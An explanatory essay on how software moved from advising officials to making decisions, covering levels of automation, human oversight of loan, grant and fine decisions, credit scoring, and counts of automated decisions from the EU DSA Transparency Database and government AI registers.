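# From Decision Support to Automated Decisions, and Why the Change Raises Concerns About Transparency

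## What is the difference between a system that advises and one that decides?

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An automated decision system is software whose output takes effect without a person weighing the individual case. Banks, benefit offices, hospitals and employers use both, sometimes for the same task. For example, one lender may have staff read a credit score before they answer an applicant, while another sends an answer automatically based on the score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an email spam filter, which is clearly automated because it moves messages out of the inbox before anyone looks at them. Systems that affect people's money, health or work are often harder to classify, because a person is usually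 involved somewhere in the process but it is not obvious what they contribute.

A human in the loop, in the broad sense, is a person who must approve, or may change, a system's output before it takes effect. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Whether someone may override the system depends on their discretion, which is their freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case. A benefits officer has some discretion if they may waive a deadline for a claimant in hospital, but none if they must apply the deadline to everyone, whether or not they use a computer.

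Transparency is the availability of information about a decision, the system that made it and the organisation behind it, in a form its audience can use. Publishing ten thousand lines of source code, for example, does very little to help a borrower who has been refused a loan. Opacity is the absence of such usable information. A company may keep its formula secret, the reader may lack the training to follow it, or the model may be so complex that even its developers cannot say how it reached a result. An explanation is narrower than transparency because it covers only why a particular decision came out as it did. An organisation can publish a good deal about its system without giving any one person an explanation.

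### Recommendations and decisions

In *Social Responsibility of Algorithms*, the decision analyst Alexis Tsoukiàs (2020) defines a decision as "an irreversible allocation of resources to tasks or actions". Software decides if it makes the allocation and some action follows, but only recommends if it passes a proposal to someone else, generally a human, who then makes the allocation. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A thermostat that switches on a boiler decides, while a neural network that marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist recommends.

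The definition works better if "irreversible" refers to a decision's consequences rather than to whether the decision can be changed. A bank can reopen a refused loan application a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat that the loan was for, and the bank may have lent the money to somebody else.

Tsoukiàs found that very few systems in 2020 had full decision autonomy by this test, and those mostly handled low-level actions in automatically controlled devices such as self-driving vehicles. Systems for credit scoring, college admissions and screening job candidates mainly made recommendations. But he added that people usually follow these recommendations and rarely contest them, so everyone ends up talking about them as decisions. The test shows who formally makes the allocation, but not whether that person's judgement played any part in it.

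### Ten levels of automation

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator could steer a mechanical arm by hand or give part of the job to a computer and supervise. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), they proposed ten levels between full human control and full computer control. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the list was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

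The version that most people now cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
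| 4 | Suggests one option | Following it, or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or declining |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it | Waiting to hear |
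| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The 1978 list worded its lowest level differently. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the person at that level as doing the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. So even the least automated case on the original list included some automation.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6. At level 5, nothing comes out without the person's approval. At level 6, the output comes out anyway, and the person can only divert it. Baum and Laux call the first role "in the loop" and the second "on the loop", whereas the broad sense of "in the loop" given above covers both. Under their definition, a clerk who signs four hundred refusals in a morning without reading them is still in the loop,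 because the sign-off is mandatory. Some readers will find this odd, but Baum and Laux accept it because their categories describe a person's causal position. They say separately that this position is typically not enough for effective oversight, which also takes information, capacity and authority.

Other authors use these labels differently, so a reader learns rather little from the label alone. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a hospital model that judges whether patients are eligible for emergency care. In one arrangement, the model's output bars the patient automatically. In another, a nurse must approve or override the output before anyone acts on it. The guide calls this second arrangement "human-over-the-loop", but Baum and Laux would put the nurse in the loop because no one can act until she decides. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023)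 classes automated credit lending as "on the loop" as long as people can override the result afterwards, and as "out of the loop" once they cannot.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "loop" for deployed decision systems. Sheridan's undersea vehicles had a real loop, in which sensors sent information up to the operator and the operator sent commands back down to the motors. A decision system draws its information from many places, and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the term survives because it reassures people, as "green" does on packaging. They recommend asking in each case what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect. This seems right as a working rule, although the term is now too common to avoid.

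### Four stages of a decision

A single level is also too crude to describe a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four classes of function, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank's computer may fetch an applicant's payment records and calculate a score with no human input, which is level 10 for gathering and analysis. It may then only suggest a refusal to an officer, which is level 4 for the choice. Once the officer has chosen, it may print and post the letter by itself, which is level 10 for carrying out the action. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a system completes the user's chosen action at level 10, then suggests what the user might conclude from the data, which is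 level 4.

Such a bank's process is therefore automated at some stages and advisory at another, and the automated stages constrain the advisory one. If the payment records wrongly include someone else's missed payment, the officer receives a score that already includes the error and may have no way to notice it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), called the one-dimensional list of levels "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should seek a high degree of both. Loan software, for example, might collect and check every document automatically while letting the officer correct any entry and watch the score change. That would provide more automation than a paper file allows, and arguably more control too. *Discovering the Sweet Spot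 of Human-Computer Configurations* reports Sidney Dekker and David Woods's complaint that lists of levels make design look like conjuring and assume that technology can simply replace people. Parasuraman and colleagues had conceded part of this at the outset, writing that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Sheridan responded to the charge that the levels gave designers no guidance by saying that they were never intended for that purpose in the 1978 report.

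### One loan, three settings

Consider an invented lender with a very simple formula:

score = 40 + 10 × (income ÷ €10,000) − 5 × (missed payments)

The lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and three missed payments scores 40 + 30 − 15 = 55, five points short. With two missed payments, she would have scored 60 and been approved.

**An officer sees the score and decides.** This is level 4 for the choice of action, and the software is a decision support system. Suppose the applicant can show that all three missed payments fell during a hospital stay and that she has since caught up. An officer with discretion may override the software and approve the loan, or may still refuse it. Either way, someone has thought about her case and can explain the outcome to her.

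That holds only if the officer had information besides the score. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, asks whether a human being has really made a credit decision when a bank employee relies on the system's output and has no independent information about the applicant. He thinks a person needs information beyond the output to contribute anything meaningful. An officer who sees only a score of 55 can tell the applicant only that her score was too low. Meyer also describes a measure he developed with Douer, which defines a person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the person removes. If the officer refuses everyone below 60 and approves everyone else, the score alone determines the outcome, so the officer's share is zero.

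**Refusal is the default unless an officer objects.** At level 6, the software marks the application as refused, and the letter goes out at the end of the day unless someone stops it. If an officer objects, there is again a person with a reason for the decision. If no one objects, the officer may have read the file and agreed, or may not have read it at all, and the applicant gets the same letter either way. If she telephones, an officer who read the file can explain why they let the refusal stand, but one who didn't can only open it then and look for reasons that fit the result.

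Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening has some value even when it doesn't change a particular output, because a watchful person would have stopped a faulty one. This value exists only when someone is watching, so the bank's software cannot be classified by examining the software alone. When the officer studies each file, a person weighs the individual case. If the officer stops doing so, the same program works as an automated decision system, because its output takes effect without that review.

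**The refusal goes out automatically.** This is level 7 or higher, depending on what the bank's staff are told about it. Nobody at the bank has formed a view of the applicant. Yet the refusal is easy to explain exactly: her missed payments took 15 points off her score, and one fewer would have been enough for approval. Any employee with access to the formula and her file could tell her this, and the bank could include it in the letter. In this respect, she may be better off than with an officer who had discretion and would not discuss how they used it.

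The applicant cannot get a reason why her three missed payments, in her circumstances, should count like anyone else's. The people who wrote the formula come closest to having one. Somebody chose to take off five points for a missed payment, and somebody set the threshold at 60. Tsoukiàs insists that every system relies on somebody's preferences or values to get from raw data to a decision or a recommendation. The people who wrote the formula can defend it as a rule for borrowers in general, but they have never heard of this applicant.

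The arithmetic is the same in all three settings, so they must differ in some other way. Tsoukiàs distinguishes between tracing what an algorithm did, explaining the result to the people concerned, and giving the ultimate reasons for it. In any of the settings, anyone who has a formula this short can trace the result. Explaining it to the applicant requires the bank to be willing to show her the formula, or at least to let its staff use it. The ultimate reasons change with the setting, from those of an officer who considered the case to those of a committee that considered a rule.

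### Software and practice

The bank could move from one setting to another without changing the formula. Suppose that officers formally decide every case, and a manager then sets an hourly target and requires them to justify in writing every decision to override the score, but not decisions to agree with it. Officers still have discretion, but most will have less time and less reason to use it. The pressure for such a target comes from the difference in speed. As Meyer notes, an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully, and the organisation has to choose how much of that speed to give up.

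Tsoukiàs likewise argues that automation in general is a choice, so one should ask who made it, why, and who will bear the burden. The place where a decision happens can also move when an organisation brings in a new system. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, by Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues, examines this difficulty through case studies in aviation, adult social care and driver monitoring. Lawmakers have also had to look beyond the software. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that under UK law the question is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision.

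Whether the lender's software advises or decides therefore depends on the bank's staffing, targets and habits as well as its code. An inspector who read only the scoring code would find a formula and a threshold, but could not tell whether anyone had opened the applicant's file.

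## How did computers go from assisting officials to making the decisions?

Organisations can also move a decision from people to computers gradually, over many years. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) gave an early account of which decisions computers could take over. Gorry and Scott Morton wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for companies that had been buying computers since the mid-1950s and used them mostly for routine data processing.

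From Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, they took the idea that a decision has three phases. Someone notices that there is something to decide, works out the possible courses of action and picks one. Gorry and Scott Morton called a problem structured if an analyst could write down a procedure for all three phases, in which case a computer could handle it from start to finish. Their example was reordering stock. Suppose that a company uses 1,200 of a certain part each year, pays €50 in costs for every order it places, and pays €3 to store one part for a year. The standard formula for the cheapest order size gives

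√(2 × 1,200 × 50 ÷ 3) = √40,000 = 200 parts.

If delivery takes half a month, the company needs 50 parts to last until the order arrives. A program can therefore order 200 parts whenever stock falls to 50, so a manager no longer has to decide when to order or how much.

No one could write such a procedure for buying another company or planning a new product. For problems like these, where at least one phase still needed judgement, Gorry and Scott Morton wanted computers to give managers data and models to think with. They called this kind of system a "management decision system", but "decision support system" soon replaced that term.

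Gorry and Scott Morton expected the line between decisions a computer could make and those that needed a manager to keep shifting. Reordering stock had once required a skilled, well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did better than most people on standard items. "This line is moving down over time," they wrote. They also saw that decision support would speed up the shift, because an analyst building a system to help a manager first has to model how the manager decides, and the computer can then take over any part of the model that follows a procedure. They did not think this threatened managers, since ten new problems were waiting for every one solved, but that was less reassuring for officials whose whole job consisted of one kind of decision.

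### Student grants in the Netherlands

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced what happened to such officials at the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. In the early years, officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to award. The ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right, so officials had wide leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. In some cases they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The main check was that a superior had to sign each decision.

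The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store information about students and print officials' decisions. Even this changed the officials' work, because a computer can print a standard letter only if someone has defined the standard outcomes. Once the department had defined these, it could standardise the method for reaching them, and then the information that officials had to collect. Bovens and Zouridis attribute the change partly to this standardisation and partly to the growing number of applicants as the scheme expanded.

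By the early 1980s, computers were proposing decisions that officials accepted or rejected. Officials remained formally responsible for assessing every application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, in practice they merely pressed a button. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where no decision takes effect until a person approves it.

The Student Finance Act of 1986 removed that approval. It specified in great detail how to assess applications, and a new agency, the Informatiseringsbank, took over the work. Its staff typed students' forms into the computer, which made the decision and printed it without their input. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From 1986, the Netherlands had an automated decision system for student grants that ran entirely on rules people had written.

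Many students complained about the new agency, and its staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. The agency reorganised around 1996. It increasingly had applicants enter their own data, by floppy disk, modem or internet, and it linked its computers to those of other public bodies, such as the tax authorities. These changes gradually eliminated the typists' jobs, which had not involved making decisions.

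### Traffic fines

Traffic enforcement changed more abruptly. Until 1990, Dutch criminal law required officials to judge each speeding offence individually. A police officer could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided the cases that remained. The police, prosecutors and courts began to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but went on judging cases much as before.

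In 1990, the government moved these offences into administrative law, with fixed fines, and gave the work to a central collection agency. In a typical case, a roadside camera photographed the number plate, police clerks entered the data, and the agency's computers produced and sent the fine. No one with legal training considered the case unless the driver appealed. Drivers also had less to gain from appealing than before, because the new law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing.

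The Student Finance Act largely confirmed how officials already worked, since they had little leeway left by 1986. By contrast, the government had to change criminal law before a computer could issue fines automatically.

### Three types of bureaucracy

Bovens and Zouridis used the two cases to distinguish three types of public agency. They took the first from political scientist Michael Lipsky, who in 1980 used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive.

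| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of computers | Keeping records | Assessing cases | Running the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Staff at the centre of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

The middle column of this table includes both systems that advise officials and systems that make the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis describe the grants agency after 1986 as screen-level because its staff still typed in the forms, even though the computer by then decided every application that drew no objection. "Partial" human involvement can therefore mean work that has no influence on the outcome.

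They limited their argument to "decision-making factories", their term for agencies that handle thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. They expected the change to go furthest in those agencies where the law already had an if-then form. A programmer can easily code a rule that reduces a grant by a set amount when parents earn more than a set income, but a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to code. High volume also helped, because automation was worth its cost when many people did similar work. Centralisation helped too, because dozens of independent offices would each have had less reason to build a system.

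None of this was enough unless legal experts and system designers wanted the change and had the backing of managers who cared about efficiency. Once an agency had begun, each new system tended to create pressure to centralise the agency further and make its rules more precise, which made the next system easier to build.

Two Dutch cases cannot show how common the pattern was, though Bovens and Zouridis point to similar findings about other agencies. Nearly two decades later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reviewed the research that had followed and found that it only partly confirmed the earlier account. Inspectors, for example, lost some leeway to computers but behaved strategically to protect the rest. Other researchers found that front-line discretion had survived but become harder to see. Officials can sometimes adjust the data they enter to get the result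 they want. These findings qualify the idea that computers eliminate discretion, but they mostly concern agencies where people still enter data or supplement the system.

Zouridis and colleagues also examined how the Netherlands handled child benefit and income tax in the mid-2010s. When a municipality registers a birth, it sends the data to the benefit agency, which prepares an application for the parents to check. A computer then decides most cases. When the child reaches an age at which the amount changes, the computer adjusts the payment without a new application. These programs only put data into formulas. Zouridis and colleagues quote the Norwegian legal scholar Jon Bing, who said of a similar housing-aid system that nobody would want to call it artificial intelligence. Fully automating routine decisions required clear rules and reliable data, and some agencies had both by the 1980s.

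### "Primary decision makers" in the United States

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron described a similar change in the United States in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Computers had once helped people apply rules to individual cases, she wrote, but had now become "the primary decision makers". According to Citron, federal and state agencies began using computers to assist officials in the 1970s. Budget shortfalls in the 1990s then gave agencies a reason to automate more of their work, which the internet and cheaper, more powerful systems made possible. Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43% after it automated the administration of benefits. Citron argued more broadly that legal procedures designed for human officials were inadequate for this change.

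She distinguished fully automated systems from mixed ones. A fully automated system applies a policy without human intervention. For example, a program compares the names of enrolled pupils with those of families who receive certain benefits, and registers the matching children for free or cheaper school lunches.

Mixed systems involve people to very different degrees. Some systems decide first and allow an appeal afterwards. If a doctor bills Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for twelve services when the state normally covers ten, the system may pay for ten without checking for exceptional circumstances. A person considers the claim only if the doctor asks for a review, much as Dutch students had to object before anyone looked at their applications. In other systems, officials take part before the decision. Florida's staff interviewed applicants by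 telephone to judge whether hardship justified extending their payments, then entered the answer into the computer. Citron also counts websites that tell citizens which benefits they might qualify for as mixed systems, although these make no decision for the agency.

Some of Citron's examples fit poorly with the phrase "primary decision makers". In Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, the computer recommended whether someone was eligible and how much they should receive, and a worker reviewed the recommendation and issued the final decision. Citron mentions the Florida arrangement in a footnote to her passage on the historical change. Such a system was the primary decision maker only if workers rarely changed its results, and its formal design does not show how often they did.

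Florida's workers made the final decision on the applications they received, but the system could still prevent people from applying. Applicants had to apply online and pick their status from a menu, which in 2005 had no option for a relative claiming on behalf of a child. State law allowed such claims, but workers could not accept them because there was no other way to apply. After a lawsuit, the department agreed to correct the form.

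Citron and Calo (2019), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that computers generally assisted American officials in the twentieth century and make agency decisions themselves in the twenty-first. This describes the general direction fairly, but the dates are less exact than it suggests. Dutch computers were deciding grants in 1986, and Tsoukiàs found in 2020 that most systems still formally only recommended decisions.

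### Rules estimated from past cases

People wrote the rules for all of these public systems, even if programmers sometimes made mistakes in coding them. Lenders had meanwhile begun to use another kind of rule, credit scoring, in which a statistical model calculates a number from data about borrowers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), underwriters used to judge each loan application from experience, sometimes with the help of their employer's guidelines. This was slow, and two underwriters could weigh the same facts differently. Credit scores replaced or supplemented their judgement. BankersOnline, a trade site for bank staff, describes credit scoring as a relatively young science in the mid-1970s, when officials were drafting the American rules on credit discrimination.

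A simple example shows where such a number comes from. The invented lender of the previous section took five points off for each missed payment because somebody had chosen that figure. Suppose that it instead looks up 2,000 past borrowers. Of the 1,000 with no missed payments, 50 failed to repay their loans, so the odds of failure were 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Of the 1,000 with one missed payment, 100 failed to repay, so the odds were 100 to 900, or about 0.111. One missed payment therefore went with odds about 2.11 times as high. Logistic regression, a common statistical method for this kind of problem, uses the natural logarithm of that ratio as the weight:

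log-odds of failure = −2.94 + 0.75 × (missed payments)

If only 60 borrowers in the second group had failed to repay, the same calculation would have given a weight of 0.19. With more inputs, such as income and age of account, the software looks for the set of weights that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. This is a simple form of machine learning, and nobody at the lender has to decide how much a missed payment should count.

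People still decide which borrowers to include, what counts as failing to repay and how high a risk to accept. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that when an organisation works this way, debate shifts from how each criterion should affect the decision to what the model should predict. A lender that predicts missed instalments will get different weights from one that predicts its own profit, though both may call the result a credit score.

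Estimating a rule is also a separate step from automating the decision. An underwriter can consult an estimated score and still make the decision, while a speed camera system can apply a written rule without anyone's judgment. From early on, credit scores could either inform a person's decision or replace it. The American regulation on equal credit opportunity, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), defines a scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines whether they are creditworthy, either alone or together with an evaluation of other information. The Federal Reserve reported that lenders also came to use scores to set prices, manage accounts and choose who would receive unsolicited offers of credit.

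### Decisions that used to need judgement

Credit scoring showed that a lender could automate a judgement without getting its underwriters to explain how they made it. Developers of expert systems, a popular approach to automation a few decades ago, had asked specialists how they reasoned and written the answers into software as rules. Barocas and colleagues say that this approach failed for many reasons, including that people cannot always explain their own reasoning. Developers eventually began collecting examples that people had already labelled and using a program to find a rule that reproduced the labels.

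A school can automate essay marking in this way by giving a program many essays with the marks that teachers awarded. The program looks for features of the text that predict the marks, so no teacher has to say what makes an essay good. If the school has no past judgements it wants to copy, it can have the program predict an outcome instead, as the lender did. Barocas and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where officers traditionally weigh an applicant's achievements, character and circumstances together. A college could instead train a model on former students' records and admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. But Barocas and colleagues point out that this would favour people who take easy classes, and that admissions officers usually want other things as well, such as students with varied interests. The decision would be easier to automate partly because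 the college had replaced it with a narrower one.

According to Tsoukiàs, automated decisions moved beyond their older forms because far more data became available and because deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, made it possible to find complicated correlations in those data and predict from them accurately. Developers could then use photographs, speech and free text, for which nobody had managed to write adequate rules.

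Gorry and Scott Morton had expected computers to take over decisions as people came to understand those decisions better. The company that automated its reordering could explain why the formula gave 200 parts. Learned models removed the need for that understanding wherever there were enough past cases to learn from. Barocas and colleagues describe how an essay-marking model might give higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary. Its marks might match teachers' marks fairly often, because better essays tend to use such vocabulary. But the model would not check whether the argument was coherent or the facts were right, and a school that only compared its marks with the teachers' would not notice.

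## How many decisions are now made without a person?

Nobody keeps a general count of automated decisions. The largest partial count covers online platforms in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must give the user a notice explaining why, called a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy without personal details to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. In each copy, the platform labels its decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

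In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. That is about 1.6 billion automated decisions, or 9 million a day.

### What the 43% measures

The figure covers only restrictions, such as removing a post, hiding a product listing or suspending an account. If a platform's software checks a post and leaves it up, the platform files nothing, even though no person looked at that post either.

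The figure also leaves out how platforms found the content, which they record in a separate field. FOSDEM's *Unlocking Transparency in Platforms' Content Moderation Activities* (2025), a set of slides from an open-source software conference, includes a sample record of a violent post that a platform disabled. The platform had not found the post automatically, but its decision to disable it was partly automated. The record does not show how much of that decision the software made. A decision could be "partly automated" whether a moderator studied the post with a risk score beside it or approved removals as fast as they appeared.

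The total also depends heavily on a few marketplaces. In *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard describes building a public search tool from the Commission's monthly data. Google Shopping accounted for the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about product listings that did not belong on the service. Maynard warns that almost any sum across platforms "is really just measuring Google Shopping".

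Suppose that one marketplace files 600 statements, all for fully automated decisions, and all other platforms together file 400, of which 100 are for fully automated decisions. The overall share of fully automated decisions is 70%. If the marketplace has fewer bad listings the next year and files only 300 statements, the share falls to 57%, although no platform has changed how it makes decisions.

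The real totals have moved much more than that. The six-month total on the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page was 10.7 billion in April 2025. By late June 2026 the Commission showed only 2.4 billion, and the total then rose by more than half in ten weeks. The eight largest social media platforms together filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, about a quarter of even the lowest of these totals. The 43% therefore reflects how shops' listings are removed more than how social networks treat what people write. A seller can lose real income when a listing disappears, but few people would think of this when they ask how many decisions computers now make about them.

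### Social media platforms

Several researchers have excluded marketplaces from their analyses. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, examined 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically and that automated decisions were faster. TikTok relied more on people to find content in France, where its median decision took more than 30 days.

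One company, TikTok, dominates this sample too, with 235 million of the statements, or 54%. It also reported employing more moderators than any of the others, about one for every 21,000 monthly users, compared with one for every 190,000 at Facebook. A company can therefore automate a high share of its decisions and still employ many human moderators. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that TikTok's moderators may handle the more difficult cases.

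Platforms choose the labels themselves, but others can now check some of them. Large platforms must also publish regular reports of their moderation totals, and since July 2025 these reports have had to follow a standard template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the template uses the same categories as the database, so anyone can compare the two.

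*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) did this for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The table gives the paper's counts of restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for violations of their terms. These restrictions make up most of the statements. The two columns should match.

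| Platform | Restrictions in the database (millions) | Restrictions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| X | None | 20.9 |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 49.0 | 48.3 |

The platforms listed a total of about 794 million restrictions in their own reports, while the database contains about 625 million. If the reports are right, roughly one restriction in five never reached the database.

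The automation labels are also inconsistent. TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, although Meta, their owner, described extensive automated moderation in its reports. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but its own report showed very high levels of fully automated moderation. These three platforms filed nearly two thirds of the 630 million statements. If Pinterest alone had labelled its partly automated decisions as fully automated, the fully automated share across all eight platforms would have risen by about 27 percentage points.

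When Trujillo and colleagues treated partly automated decisions as automated, the difference between Facebook's two accounts became fairly small. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from what companies mean by "partly". That does not explain the statements from X, which labelled nearly all of them as not automated and dated almost every decision to the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for 2024, when X reported no delay in any of its statements.

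In most of these discrepancies, platforms disclose more automation in their reports than in the database, so the database probably understates how much software decides on social media. Nobody has published a similar check for the marketplaces that make up most of the 43%, so the overall figure could be wrong in either direction. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met the platforms to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the two sources, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

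### Government registers

Governments publish lists of systems, but it is hard to tell from these lists how many decisions the systems make. One entry might be a chatbot that a single team is testing or a program that decides every case in a country. The computer that awarded Dutch student grants after 1986 would have been a single entry.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) draws on 8,368 records covering 72 countries, including records from the British, Dutch, Canadian and American national registers. It cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of them required agencies to list their uses of AI, and ten more kept voluntary lists.

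The records cannot simply be added up to count systems either, because some describe a system, others a use or an application, and the same system can appear in more than one source. Registers also contain different questions about human involvement. One may cover whether human review is required, and another whether a person takes part in the final decision. Das and Guha had to combine such questions into a single field, which is reasonable for comparing the contents of registers but cannot separate systems that advise from systems that decide. They also found that registers with more questions often had many blank answers. They warn against reading any register, including the Dutch and American ones, as a direct measure of how much AI a government uses.

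The United Kingdom asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool in a standard format. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* says the purpose is to be open about how tools "support decisions", and the published examples mostly fit that description. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast, which makes no decision about anyone. UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, a trade press article, reported that trained staff remained behind the final decision in every case where civil servants used these tools to decide more quickly, though this was the departments' own description.

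By April 2026 there were 125 records of public-sector tools, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a privately run collection of the same records, later reached 136 from 73 bodies. Government departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March 2025. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments. Most of the wider public sector, including local councils, is only encouraged to take part, and the rules allow exemptions, for example where publication could harm law enforcement. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) adds that a body can use a tool without recording it and face no formal consequence.

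Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% were for internal use. Internal tools can still affect the public, as when an official uses one to sort applications, so this figure does not show how many of the systems make decisions about people outside government. The paper also found that the register systematically obscures the discretion staff exercise in using these systems. The register includes both early projects and tools in daily use.

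Since 2019, Canadian federal agencies have also had to complete an impact assessment when they deploy an automated decision system. These assessments are more relevant to the question because they deal specifically with decisions. But agencies complete them mainly in advance, so even a full set would show what agencies planned to automate, but not how many people were affected.

Which systems a register includes can depend on whether its title refers to algorithms or AI. A municipal algorithm register examined in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) lists Avola, a tool that applies coded legal rules to help caseworkers assess whether someone is eligible for welfare. An official compiling a list of AI systems might leave out such a tool, and the same could happen to the Dutch child benefit program. Some of the systems with the most complete control over outcomes are old and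 simple, so a government could publish a thorough AI inventory and still omit them.

### Few autonomous systems, many automated decisions

The British records support Tsoukiàs's 2020 view that most systems only recommend and very few decide on their own, at least for government tools as departments describe them. The platform figures seem to contradict it, since they show 1.6 billion decisions in six months.

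Tsoukiàs was describing kinds of systems, whereas the database counts each time a system acts. A single program that hides listings can make more decisions in an hour than a benefits office makes in a year. Hiding a listing also meets his own test for a decision, because the software makes the change without first proposing it to anyone. His account remains plausible as a description of how most organisations formally arrange important decisions about people, but it is a poor guide to how many decisions are automated. It was already incomplete in 2020, when computers were deciding most child benefit cases in the Netherlands.

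Newer systems do not fit easily into either count. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and it may make many small choices during one task. Researchers measure its autonomy in other ways.

### Decisions nobody counts

The largest gap in the data is in the private sector. No public source counts how many job applicants software rejects, how many insurance premiums it sets or how many loans it refuses without a person considering the case. Government registers mainly cover public bodies, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report restrictions on what users post. The EU database of these reports therefore includes LinkedIn's removals of fake job offers, which were unusually numerous on 8 May 2024, according to Shahi and colleagues, but not rejections of job applicants by employers' software.

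The companies may well have the numbers. A lender that sends refusals automatically must store each application and its outcome, and could count them in minutes. Surveys of whether companies use AI cannot replace such counts, because a bank would answer yes whether it automated one decision in a thousand or all of them.

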